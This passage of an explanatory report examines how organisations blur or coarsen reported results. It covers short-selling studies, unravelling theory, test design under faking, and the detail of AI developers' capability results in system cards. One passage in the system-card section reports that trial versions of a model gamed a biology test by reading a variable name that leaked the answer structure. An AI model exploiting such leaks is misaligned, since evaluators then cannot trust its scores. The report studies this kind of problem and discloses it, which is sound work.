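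Japan did not choose these companies at random, and the rule came during a financial crisis. Coarsening might also not show up there because nervous managers have much less freedom to widen a range. The Tokyo Stock Exchange expects listed companies to forecast annual sales and earnings as single figures.

| Study | Source of scrutiny | Did scrutiny come first? | Did companies remove detail? | Evidence of evasion |
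|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Looser rules on short selling, US | Yes, by design | Yes, through wider ranges for bad news | Inferred from the good-news comparison and executives' incentives |
| Clinch and colleagues | Looser rules on short selling, US | Yes, by design | No, they issued more and earlier bad-news forecasts | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Looser rules on short selling, US | Yes, by design | No, they issued more long-run good-news forecasts | None, though the researchers infer a wish to deter short sellers |
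| Moriwaki and Shuto | Public reports of large short positions, Japan | Yes, but during a financial crisis | No, they revised forecasts more often | None |

### Did the experiment change anything that managers would notice?

Black and colleagues doubt that it did. The old rules delayed a typical short sale by minutes, which hardly matters to someone betting on a company's decline over months. Some trading venues did not apply the rules at all, including two that handled about 40% of the trading in Nasdaq companies.

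If the rules had held short sellers back, lifting them should have raised short interest, the share of a company's stock that short sellers have sold and not yet bought back. Clinch and colleagues rely on a finding by Grullon and colleagues that short interest rose by 19% at pilot firms around the announcement. Black and colleagues rebuilt the sample as closely as they could, with 2,954 companies, and could not confirm the increase. They estimated that short interest at pilot and control firms differed by 0.04% of outstanding shares during the experiment, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also found no reliable difference in share returns.

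The daily volume of short sales did rise. But dealers and arbitrage traders also sell short, often for brief periods, so higher volume does not necessarily mean that more people were betting against the companies.

Managers might still have feared something that never happened. Black and colleagues searched the business press and letters to the SEC about the experiment, and found no sign that managers had opposed it. In 1993, by contrast, managers had fought loudly against a proposal to count stock options as an expense. Clinch and colleagues cite a New York Stock Exchange survey in which 85% of executives wanted the old rules back as soon as possible. The survey dates from 2008, after the experiment and during the financial crisis, so it is weak evidence about what managers feared in 2005. The lack of recorded opposition doesn't rule out private worry, as Black and colleagues accept, but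 it makes widespread fear less plausible.

Black and colleagues then re-tested four well-known studies of the experiment, using a sample and method they had fixed in advance. None of the main results was statistically significant. Li and Zhang's study was not among the four, but Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016) was. It had reported that pilot firms reduced earnings management, the use of accounting discretion to steer reported profit, based on comparing each company with another of similar profitability. Even in that study's original sample, the effect lost significance when Black and colleagues matched companies on the current year's profitability instead of the previous year's. So the experiment doesn't provide firm evidence that scrutiny makes companies manipulate less, either.

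In a later paper, *The Road to False Positives* (2025), Black, Desai and colleagues re-examined ten of the more than 80 studies that report indirect effects of the experiment. Using a simple method, they could not reproduce the main result of any of the ten.

### One experiment and 434 outcomes

Researchers kept returning to the experiment because random selection by a regulator is rare. Each new effect they tested for raised the chance of at least one false positive. At the usual 5% standard of significance, a test for an effect that doesn't exist gives a false positive one time in twenty. With *n* independent tests of this kind, even if different teams run them in different years, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for twenty tests.

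Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested using the SEC's experiment. The original papers reported 219 of them as statistically significant, but only about a tenth remained so after a correction for the number of tests.

Luck alone can't explain the 219 significant results. If the experiment had affected nothing, about 22 of 434 honest tests would have come out significant. Either many of the effects are real, or researchers tended to report the samples and methods that gave a result. Black and colleagues' failed re-tests make the second explanation more likely, at least for the studies they checked.

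Heath and colleagues also calculated how strong a new result should be to be credible. They measured strength with the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A single test needs a t-statistic of about 1.96. They estimate that a finding needs about 2.5 if five others from the same experiment came before it, and about 3.0 if twenty did. The first paper they counted on the SEC experiment had already tested 28 outcomes, which put the threshold at 3.07.

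Li and Zhang report their main estimate as significant at the 5% level and use the 1% level for stronger results elsewhere, so its t-statistic is probably between 1.96 and 2.58. That would be enough if researchers had used the experiment to test only this question, but it falls short of the standard corrected for multiple tests.

A finding that fails a strict standard may still be true, because such corrections discard some real effects along with the spurious ones. Heath and colleagues warn against relying on significance alone and recommend looking for corroboration. Li and Zhang have some, since they found no significant effect for good news and a larger effect where financial officers had more at stake. But all of this evidence comes from the same companies and the same experiment, so a convincing confirmation would need a different source of scrutiny.

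Spillovers between companies could also have hidden a real effect. *Potential Pilot Problems* (2019) finds that when the SEC lifted the rules for everyone in 2007, short sellers became much more aggressive even in shares that were already exempt. A change aimed at one group of companies can evidently affect others. If control firms also came under more pressure during the experiment, comparing them with pilot firms would understate the effect of that pressure.

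Given these criticisms, the 17% figure is suggestive but a poor basis for predicting how much detail any organisation would drop. The contrary findings of Clinch and Chen are no more reliable, because they rest on the same experiment and the same doubtful assumption that it put managers under real pressure.

### Short sellers compared with a forensic test

None of these studies concerns a forensic test. Short sellers may run such tests when they look for targets, but neither the US experiment nor the Japanese rule gave them a new one. The US experiment changed how easy it was to bet against a company, and the Japanese rule changed how much publicity such bets received.

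A manager who blurs a bad forecast wants investors to react less to the news, whereas one who fears a rounding test wants to hide a pattern across many quarters, and may want to hide it even when every quarter's news is good. We should therefore not expect responses to forensic tests to show the split between good and bad news that Li and Zhang found.

An earnings forecast describes something that hasn't happened yet, so its range may reflect real doubt. The company also has to report the actual earnings per share, to the cent, soon after the quarter ends, which means a wide range only delays the detail. An organisation that gives a range for a result it has already measured, such as an AI developer's score of 49% on a finished test, need never give the exact figure.

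These differences limit what a positive result from the experiment could prove. A negative result would also be limited evidence, because the experiment put little pressure on companies. Companies that ignored a few minutes' delay to short sales might respond quite differently to a statistical screen that could put them on a regulator's list.

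## Why do readers not treat a vague report as the worst case?

Vagueness helps a reporter only if readers don't assume the worst. If investors read a forecast of "14 to 18 cents" as 14 cents, a manager gains nothing by widening the range. Two economists argued in 1981 that sensible readers will always assume the worst, so reporters end up disclosing everything even if no law requires it. The logic of this argument, which economists call unravelling, is sound, so where vague reports persist, at least one of its premises must be false.

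### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may label the box vaguely but not falsely. Suppose the seller writes "at least six apples". If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude there are exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. Buyers always assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller may as well print the true number.

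Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows the same process in steps. Students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. Each round halves the gap between the silent students' average and 2.0, until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing it.

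*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves the result without arguing in rounds. A seller can always get the product's true value by disclosing everything, so no seller accepts less. Buyers who draw correct inferences pay the true value on average, so one seller could get more only if another got less. Every seller therefore gets exactly the true value.

The argument also applies to the AI developer from the earlier example, except that the developer wants a low score. A developer whose model scored 12%, 30% or 48% would gain by publishing the figure. Readers should therefore take "below threshold" to mean 49%.

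### What the argument takes for granted

Unravelling only works if the reporter can't lie about the result and readers know the reporter has it. Exact disclosure must also be free, and readers must draw the right inference from a vague report and agree on which results are bad.

Grossman rules out lying by assuming that buyers can check a claim at no cost after the sale, for example by counting the apples. A seller who refused to guarantee a claim would then look like a liar. Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's score so easily, and even a true score can make the model look better than it is if the tester gave up too early. Readers have less reason to punish a developer for leaving out an exact figure when that figure would prove less.

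Readers may also disagree about what counts as bad. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns reporters who don't know their audience's preferences. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a regulator but attract a customer who wants help defending a network, so readers have no single worst case to assume. Smith describes a related model by Wagenhofer (1990), in which good news can provoke someone else to harm the firm, for example by entering its market. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate results.

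Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. The developer whose model scored 49%, 30% and 62% on three tests would publish its two best scores, 30% and 49%, if it had room for only two. A careful reader would infer that the third score was at least 49%, but only if they knew there was a third test.

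Even if every premise holds, a forensic test may lack data. Milgrom's proof guarantees only that readers get the information relevant to their decision. If readers care only whether the model reached 50%, they learn all they need from "below threshold", and the developer whose model scored 12% gains nothing by being more exact. Similarly, investors who look only at whole cents won't penalise a company for hiding the tenths digit. The forensic tester needs that digit, but the company's reason to disclose it comes from how investors react.

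### When the reporter may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but wouldn't affect future earnings. As Smith presents it, Dye's answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one, because uninformed managers can't prove that they know nothing.

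For a worked example, let results be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher results better, and let the reporter have a result half the time. Call the value that readers attach to silence *T*. Reporters with a result below *T* stay silent, and those with a better one disclose it. The silent reporters are therefore a mixture of two groups:

- Half of all reporters have no result. On average, their quality is 0.5.
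- A further *T*/2 of all reporters have a result below *T*. On average, their quality is *T*/2.

The average quality of a silent reporter is

(½ × ½ + *T*/2 × *T*/2) / (½ + *T*/2) = (1 + *T*²) / (2 + 2*T*).

Readers judge silence correctly if this average equals *T*, which gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A reporter with a result of 0.1 can therefore stay silent and be treated as if it were 0.41. The readers' estimate is still correct on average across everyone who stays silent.

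More generally, if the reporter has no result with probability *p*, the same steps give *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

| Chance that the reporter has no result | What readers take silence to mean | Share of silent reporters who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% |

Readers shouldn't treat silence as a zero if even a few reporters have no result to disclose. If only one reporter in a hundred lacks a result, nine in ten silent reporters are hiding one, but the rest have nothing to report.

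The calculation also works for vague reports if some reporters know their result only roughly. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the general point that unravelling stops when readers are unsure what the sender knows. Suppose lower scores are better and some developers' models score between 40% and 50%, spread evenly across that band. Half of these developers know only the band, and the rest can publish either the band or their exact score. Readers should then take "40 to 50%" to mean about 46%, so a developer with an exact score of 47%, 48% or 49% does better by publishing the band.

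Smith doubts that this explanation suits earnings forecasts, because a company almost always knows something useful about its earnings. A developer that announces a verdict on a test can't claim to have no result either, but it can claim that the score is imprecise, which is partly true for a 100-question test.

### When exact figures are costly

A reporter may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive, even if everyone knows the reporter has the result. In a model by Verrecchia (1983), which Smith simplifies, disclosure has a fixed cost *c*. This might come from verifying the figure or from telling competitors something useful.

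If results are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, silent reporters have results between 0 and *T*, so readers value silence at the average, *T*/2. A reporter whose result is exactly *T* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. If disclosure costs 0.1, every reporter with a result below 0.2 stays silent, and readers value silence at 0.1. A reporter with a result of 0.15 would get only 0.05 by disclosing. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

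Readers in this model know for certain that silence hides a poor result, but they don't assume the worst, because reporters with slightly better results also find disclosure too costly. Smith notes the common criticism that this cost should vary with the result. The expected cost of facing a forensic test would vary this way, because an exact score of 49% invites suspicion when the threshold is 50%, while a score of 12% doesn't.

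Neither model reliably predicts how often organisations hide bad news. Smith points out that managers often disclose it voluntarily, and cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma in which such models couldn't explain how often they do. The models leave out reasons to disclose bad news, such as fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for openness.

### Readers who are too generous

The readers in both models reason perfectly, but people in laboratory experiments don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) let senders choose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

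Senders seemed to know this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average they predicted this accurately. Feedback matters outside the laboratory too. Someone who reads "below threshold" in a system card may never find out the score, and so may never learn to be more suspicious.

Vagueness can benefit reporters even if only a few readers are trusting. Suppose one reader in four takes reports at face value, and the reporter cares about the average reader's estimate. Every reporter has a result, and results are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If reporters can only disclose their exact result or say nothing, trusting readers assume a silent reporter's result is 0.5, and the others assume it is the true average among silent reporters. The average reader's estimate for a silent reporter is then 0.2, so silence helps only the worst fifth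 of reporters.

Almost every reporter benefits from being vague when some readers are trusting. If a reporter with a result of 0.6 says "at least 0.6", careful readers will take this to mean 0.6, and trusting readers will guess 0.8, the middle of the range from 0.6 to 1. If a quarter of readers are trusting, the average estimate rises to 0.65. Deversi and colleagues predict that senders will use open-ended ranges like this one.

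Their experiment also tested a rule requiring senders to be precise if they disclosed at all. Messages became easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed, and silence also misled naive receivers. Deversi and colleagues still conclude that the rule improved the flow of information overall and left naive receivers better off.

It isn't clear how far these experiments apply to professional readers. An analyst who follows one company for years gets more feedback than a laboratory subject and has more reason to be suspicious. But the example above still holds if there are enough trusting readers to move the average, even if they are a minority.

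### What a forensic test adds

The reporters in these models decide only how much to reveal, but forensic tests target reporters who can also manipulate the result. A reporter with a bad result can nudge it past a threshold and publish the exact altered figure, publish something vague, or publish the bad figure honestly. In an illustrative example, these choices are worth 10, 7 and 4 to the reporter, and being caught nudging subtracts 20. If the chance of detection is *d*, nudging is worth 10 − 20*d* on average.

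| Chance of detection | Average value of nudging | Best choice if vagueness is allowed | Best choice if vagueness is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | Nudge | Nudge |
| 20% | 6 | Be vague | Nudge |
| 40% | 2 | Be vague | Be honest |

At a 5% chance of detection, the reporter ignores the test. At 40%, the test works as a deterrent, but the reporter chooses a vague report over an honest one because the vague report is still worth 7 and the honest one only 4. However good the test gets, the reporter will choose honesty only if a rule forbids vague reports or readers value them at less than 4.

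The 20% row is less obvious because vagueness beats nudging once the chance of detection exceeds 15%, but honesty beats nudging only above 30%. Between 15% and 30%, a ban on vagueness would push the reporter back to nudging. A rule that requires exact figures therefore needs a reasonably strong test alongside it.

Vagueness may also weaken the test, because if many reporters stop publishing exact figures, the tester has less data and may catch fewer of those who still nudge. If the chance of detection fell from 20% to 10%, nudging would be worth 8, and reporters who had switched to vague reports would have a reason to resume nudging.

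As more reporters with bad results turn vague, readers should value vague reports less. Suppose a vague report deserves a value of 8 if the reporter has an innocent reason for it and 4 if it hides a bad result. If a quarter of vague reports hide bad results, readers who know this will value a vague report at 7. If three quarters do, they will value it at 5. The value stays above 4 as long as some vague reporters are innocent. Accurate scepticism therefore makes vagueness less attractive, but reporters with bad results still do better by being vague than by disclosing them.

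A penalty could remove the advantage of vagueness, but a reporter may gamble on escaping it. Dye (2013) models firms that have a legal duty to disclose but still weigh the penalty for silence against the chance that someone finds out. If the penalty for vagueness in the example were 5, honesty would be the better choice only if the chance of incurring the penalty were above 60%. A rule about format may achieve that, since anyone can see when a report gives a range instead of an exact figure. It is harder for a rule against hiding a whole test, because outsiders may not know that the test took place.

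### When a less revealing test tells readers more

More detail isn't always better for readers when someone can fake what a test measures. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a regulator who accounts for this risk when designing a test. Their main example is the carmakers who installed software that reduced emissions only during official testing. The regulator wants to approve only compliant products, while the maker wants approval regardless.

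If faking is hidden but expensive, the regulator can prevent wrong approvals by raising the pass mark. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the maker, faking costs 0.1 for each point added to the score, and the regulator wants to approve products with a true score of at least 50. With a pass mark of 50, makers of products that score between 41 and 49 will fake the difference. With a pass mark of 60, faking is just worthwhile for the maker of a product that scores 50, because the extra 10 points cost 1. The maker of a product that scores 49 would have to spend 1.1, so it doesn't fake. Every approval is now correct, although products with true scores between 50 and 59 pass only because their makers cheated.

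A bunching test on these results would find a cluster of scores at 60 and none between 50 and 59. This would be evidence of manipulation, but it wouldn't show that the regulator had approved any bad products.

When faking is cheaper, the regulator has to approve some noncompliant products at random, so that their makers have less reason to fake. If faking is cheaper still, the regulator also has to reject some compliant products at random. When makers can fake results at no cost and without the regulator seeing it, the regulator can't learn anything from any test.

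In all these cases, a test that reports only "pass" or "fail" can serve the regulator as well as one with more grades, because the regulator has only two decisions to choose from. Raising the pass mark and adding randomness improve the decisions, but cutting the number of grades doesn't by itself.

More grades become valuable if the regulator can detect how much faking took place. Suppose a carmaker has 100 models, 30 clean and 70 dirty, and can fake results for free. The regulator gains 1 from approving a clean model and loses 1 from approving a dirty one. If the test reports only "clean" or "dirty", the carmaker fakes clean results for 30 dirty models. The regulator then gains nothing on balance from approving the 60 models that pass, because half of them are dirty.

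Now let the regulator use a noisier test with three grades. If the carmaker doesn't fake anything, the test grades the models as follows:

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Dirty models | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The regulator approves the high and middle grades, which gives it 30 clean models and 10 dirty ones, a net gain of 20 out of a possible 30. If the carmaker fakes even one result, dirty models will outnumber clean ones in the middle grade on average, and the regulator will stop approving that grade. The carmaker's best remaining plan is to fake 30 results, which would put 20 dirty models in the high grade with the 20 clean ones and win 40 approvals, the same number it gets without faking.

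If nobody could cheat, the simpler test would be better because it would separate clean from dirty perfectly. The noisy middle grade is useful because the carmaker loses it by cheating. The best test in this setting has a continuum of passing grades, though in a numerical analysis three grades achieved at least 80% of its value. In the model, the regulator sees exactly how much faking occurs, whereas a forensic test gives only an estimate. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the idea to hold when detection is imperfect, but they don't model that case.

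Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, find that when a tester such as a regulator can't commit to its future tests, the need to deter manipulation also limits how intensively it can test. In most situations, its tests can produce either passes or failures at any given moment, but not both.

These results support less revealing tests when the decision-maker designs them in advance to make faking unprofitable, but they don't support coarsening by the reporter. A developer that sees a score of 49% and then publishes "below threshold" hasn't made the score harder to fake, and has removed the figure a forensic test would need to detect faking.

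## How detailed are the capability results that AI developers publish now?

AI developers publish some exact figures as well as phrases like "below threshold." OpenAI now reports its models' scores on biology tests to two decimal places, usually with the number of questions and the score that would have counted as a warning sign. Its reporting on cyberattacks and AI research is less consistent, and OpenAI and Anthropic both state their overall conclusions in words. Reporting on biology seems to have become more detailed since 2025, although the evidence comes mostly from one company.

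### The results in one recent card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers eight current biology tests. Four relate to the High level, which concerns models that can help novices make known biological threats. The other four relate to the Critical level, which concerns models that can help experts develop new threats or do the whole job without people.

| Test | Level | Size | Threshold | Astra's score |
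|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Packaging of viral vectors | Critical | 1,100 sequences | 0.600 | 0.528 |
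| Effects of mutations on a protein | Critical | About half of 411 mutations | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | Part of a dataset on 3 viruses and 35 receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus and a plasmid | Critical | 30 days of sequencing | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The scores in brackets count refusals as correct answers. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers its score without reducing its knowledge, so the bracketed figure is a cautious upper estimate. The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where it raises the score from 63%, well below the threshold, to 90%, above it. OpenAI uses the adjusted scores and concludes that Astra passed three of the four High thresholds, compared with two on the unadjusted scores.

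All four Critical scores fall short of their thresholds. (Where OpenAI gives results for two versions of the model, the table shows the better result.) Three of these tests were new, so readers first saw their thresholds alongside the results. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and admits that they were difficult to set, even after it surveyed 14 outside experts. How much readers can learn from an exact score depends on the threshold. Astra's 0.528 on the packaging test misses the threshold of 0.600 but would have passed one of 0.5.

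The cybersecurity results contain fewer exact figures. OpenAI ran six automated tests, and the text gives Astra's score on three of them. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, and 99.2% on 262 reverse-engineering tasks. It also broke through 10 of 22 software barriers like those OpenAI uses internally. Charts show the other three results, which the text describes only in general terms, such as "outperforms Sol" (Astra's predecessor).

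OpenAI defines the Critical level in words, so none of the six tests has a numerical threshold in the text. One way to meet the definition is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. To judge this, OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This evidence is detailed, but it contains no score that could fall just above or below a threshold.

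For AI research, the text gives an exact score for one of five tests. Astra solved 78.05% of 41 debugging problems taken from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for the High level, but the text doesn't state the threshold.

### What a reader can work out from a score

A reader who knows the exact score and the number of items can often work out how many items the model solved. Astra's 78.05% means it solved 32 of the 41 problems. If these problems are a fair sample of their kind, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 65% to 91%. The threshold must be higher than 78.05%, but a reader can't tell from the text whether Astra missed it by one problem or by nine.

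The same calculation makes one of the biology results look less certain. The test on errors in published protocols was the only High test where Astra missed the threshold, which was 54%. With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored 45.37% on 108 questions, with a margin of error of about 9.4 points, so the interval just reaches the threshold.

Exact figures can also reveal details of how a developer ran a test. Astra's unadjusted score on those 108 questions was 41.36%, which falls between the scores for 44 correct answers (40.74%) and 45 (41.67%). Unless the graders gave partial credit, the score must be an average over several runs, such as three runs with a total of 134 correct answers. On the tacit knowledge test, the two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions, the same number that Astra refused or answered only in part.

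Publishing both scores also lets readers compare ways of handling refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves out refused questions. This method gives about 60% for OpenAI's virology result, compared with OpenAI's 55.78% and 63.11%. SecureBio got 57.8% from a pre-release version of Astra on what appears to be the same test. A reader who had only one of OpenAI's scores couldn't tell how much of the difference between OpenAI's and SecureBio's results came from how each handled refusals.

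Scores are harder to compare across cards. OpenAI changed how it scores ExploitBench after its previous card, which raised the results slightly, and it replaced the grading on another cyber test because the old method made too many errors. It also warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Anyone who collects scores from several cards, as a forensic tester would have to, needs to check that the scores measure the same thing.

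OpenAI also dropped two cyber tests from the Astra card because models had come close to the maximum score, and it is considering the same for two of the High biology tests. Astra scored only 48% on one of these, the test on unpublished protocols. That score suggests the test can still measure improvement, unless many of the questions Astra missed have no clear answer.

Two older biology tests appear in the card for the last time, and OpenAI explains what was wrong with them. In one, the model had to pick out working proteins without being told that each set of five contained exactly one. Some trial versions of Astra worked this out from a computer variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI disclosed this flaw even though it could have dropped the test without mentioning it.

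### What a reader can work out from words

Readers can estimate a score from a chart without printed values, perhaps to within a point or two. A claim such as "outperforms Sol" gives them only a lower limit, and only if they know Sol's score under the same rules.

Verdicts are even less informative, and small differences in wording matter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. That wording fits a model some way below the threshold as well as one above it, so it reveals more about the strength of the evidence than about the model. Within a month, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold.

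In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-5 that it had "decided to treat" the main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and the Astra card has similar wording for the same field. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, and a cautious developer might do it for a model that hasn't reached that level. For Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI instead wrote "meets the threshold", which is a claim about the model itself.

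Anthropic often gives its verdicts as comparisons with its other models. The summary of its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, and adds that Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions). Readers have to look up the other model to interpret these comparisons. "Very low" also has no fixed meaning, so two companies could use it for quite different levels of risk.

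These are summaries, but the cards themselves contain figures. R&D World reported exact cyber results from the Opus 4.8 card. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit for 8.8% of the targets in a test on the Firefox browser, while the more capable Mythos Preview did so for 70.8%.

### How the frameworks limit what a verdict can express

OpenAI's framework has only two levels, High and Critical, so OpenAI can rate a model in each field only as below High, at High, or at Critical. In the Astra card, it rates Astra below High in AI research. A model that solved none of the 41 debugging problems would get the same rating. Adding levels below High would separate the two models. The lack of such levels matters little where OpenAI also publishes the score and the threshold, as it does in biology, but matters more where it publishes only one of them.

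Even a scale with three positions can show a change. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and determined that it met the High threshold in AI research. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public at that level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company with "admitting this rather than dodging". Like the Critical verdict in cybersecurity, the High verdict went against OpenAI's interest in staying below its thresholds.

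Anthropic has changed the kind of conclusion it publishes. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, explains that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a test rules a dangerous ability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, alongside system cards for individual ones. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than its predecessors, Anthropic must also discuss how that model affects the previous Risk Report.

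This probably gives readers more text, but they learn less from the main conclusion about what a model can do. Risk also depends on safeguards and on who has access, so a model can become much more capable while its risk stays "low". That seems to have happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered far more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 while still concluding that catastrophic risks remained low. According to the summary, reaching that conclusion took judgement, partly because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. An exact score isn't much use either when a test can no longer separate models.

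Anthropic still reports some results against thresholds. The same summary reports that Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Readers can tell from that remark that the result was close, which they couldn't tell from "not crossed" alone, but they can't tell how close it was.

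### Three cards measured against a reporting standard

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, offers a more systematic way to measure detail. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test relates to, and which results would rule it in or out.
- **Test construction:** how many questions there are, what kind they are, and how they are graded.
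- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities.
- **Performance:** the scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** how the developer reached its conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it.

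The last group also covers whether the developer wrote down in advance what would change its mind. Such a record would help anyone looking for manipulation, because a developer can't easily move a threshold it set before knowing the score.

Reed and colleagues used this standard to compare the 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the authors separately graded most of the tests on each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. They then settled their disagreements with the third author and invited the companies to object. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people might grade some items differently.

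Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one card, and eight of those were fully satisfied by at least one. But no card did nearly that well on any single test. On its best test, the Claude card at least partly satisfied 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini card 5 of 19. The o3 card's results were 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. These counts weight every criterion equally, so they are only a rough guide to how much a reader could learn from the cards.

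None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Without an example question, it can be hard to know what a score measures. The Claude card covered a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", and readers couldn't tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

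The Gemini card shows how much a missing comparison can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison is unfair to them.)

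For the o3 card, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The 59% was exact and presumably true, but the easier format hid the difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

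The table combines these findings with the 2026 cards. It covers three developers and doesn't show how Meta or xAI report their results.

| Card and field | How the results appear | What readers can compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025), virology test | Exact score without a labelled interval | Scores of human experts |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), virology test | Score without a labelled interval | Scores of human experts and a threshold |
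| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), virology test | Chart with labelled intervals | Earlier Gemini models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), cyber | Exact success rates on exploit tests | Mythos Preview |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), biology | Exact scores on all eight current tests | A numerical threshold for each test |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), cyber | Exact scores on three of six automated tests, charts for the rest | GPT-5.6 Sol, and a definition of Critical in words |
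| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), AI research | Exact score on one of five tests, charts for the rest | GPT-5.6 Sol, and a threshold that the text omits |

### Is there more detail than before?

Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they didn't measure it. They chose companies that were already among the most open. Some other companies had published no card for their leading model, or too little about biology to compare.

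The virology test allows a small comparison over time. In the Astra card, OpenAI used SecureBio's recommended format, stated the number of questions, and explained where its threshold came from. SecureBio had tested 36 virologists, who got 22.1% right on average. The 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had suggested that OpenAI share its "indicative thresholds" more publicly, and the Astra card gives one for every biology test. This is clear progress, but by only one company, in the field where it already reported the most.

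Page counts are weaker evidence. The Claude Opus 4.7 system card, from April 2026, is 232 pages long, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A card that long can still omit the figure a reader needs or make it hard to find. Where the results appear may matter more. The section on dangerous capabilities in the Astra card starts on page 71. The biology results in the GPT-6.2 card fill pages 7 to 22, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

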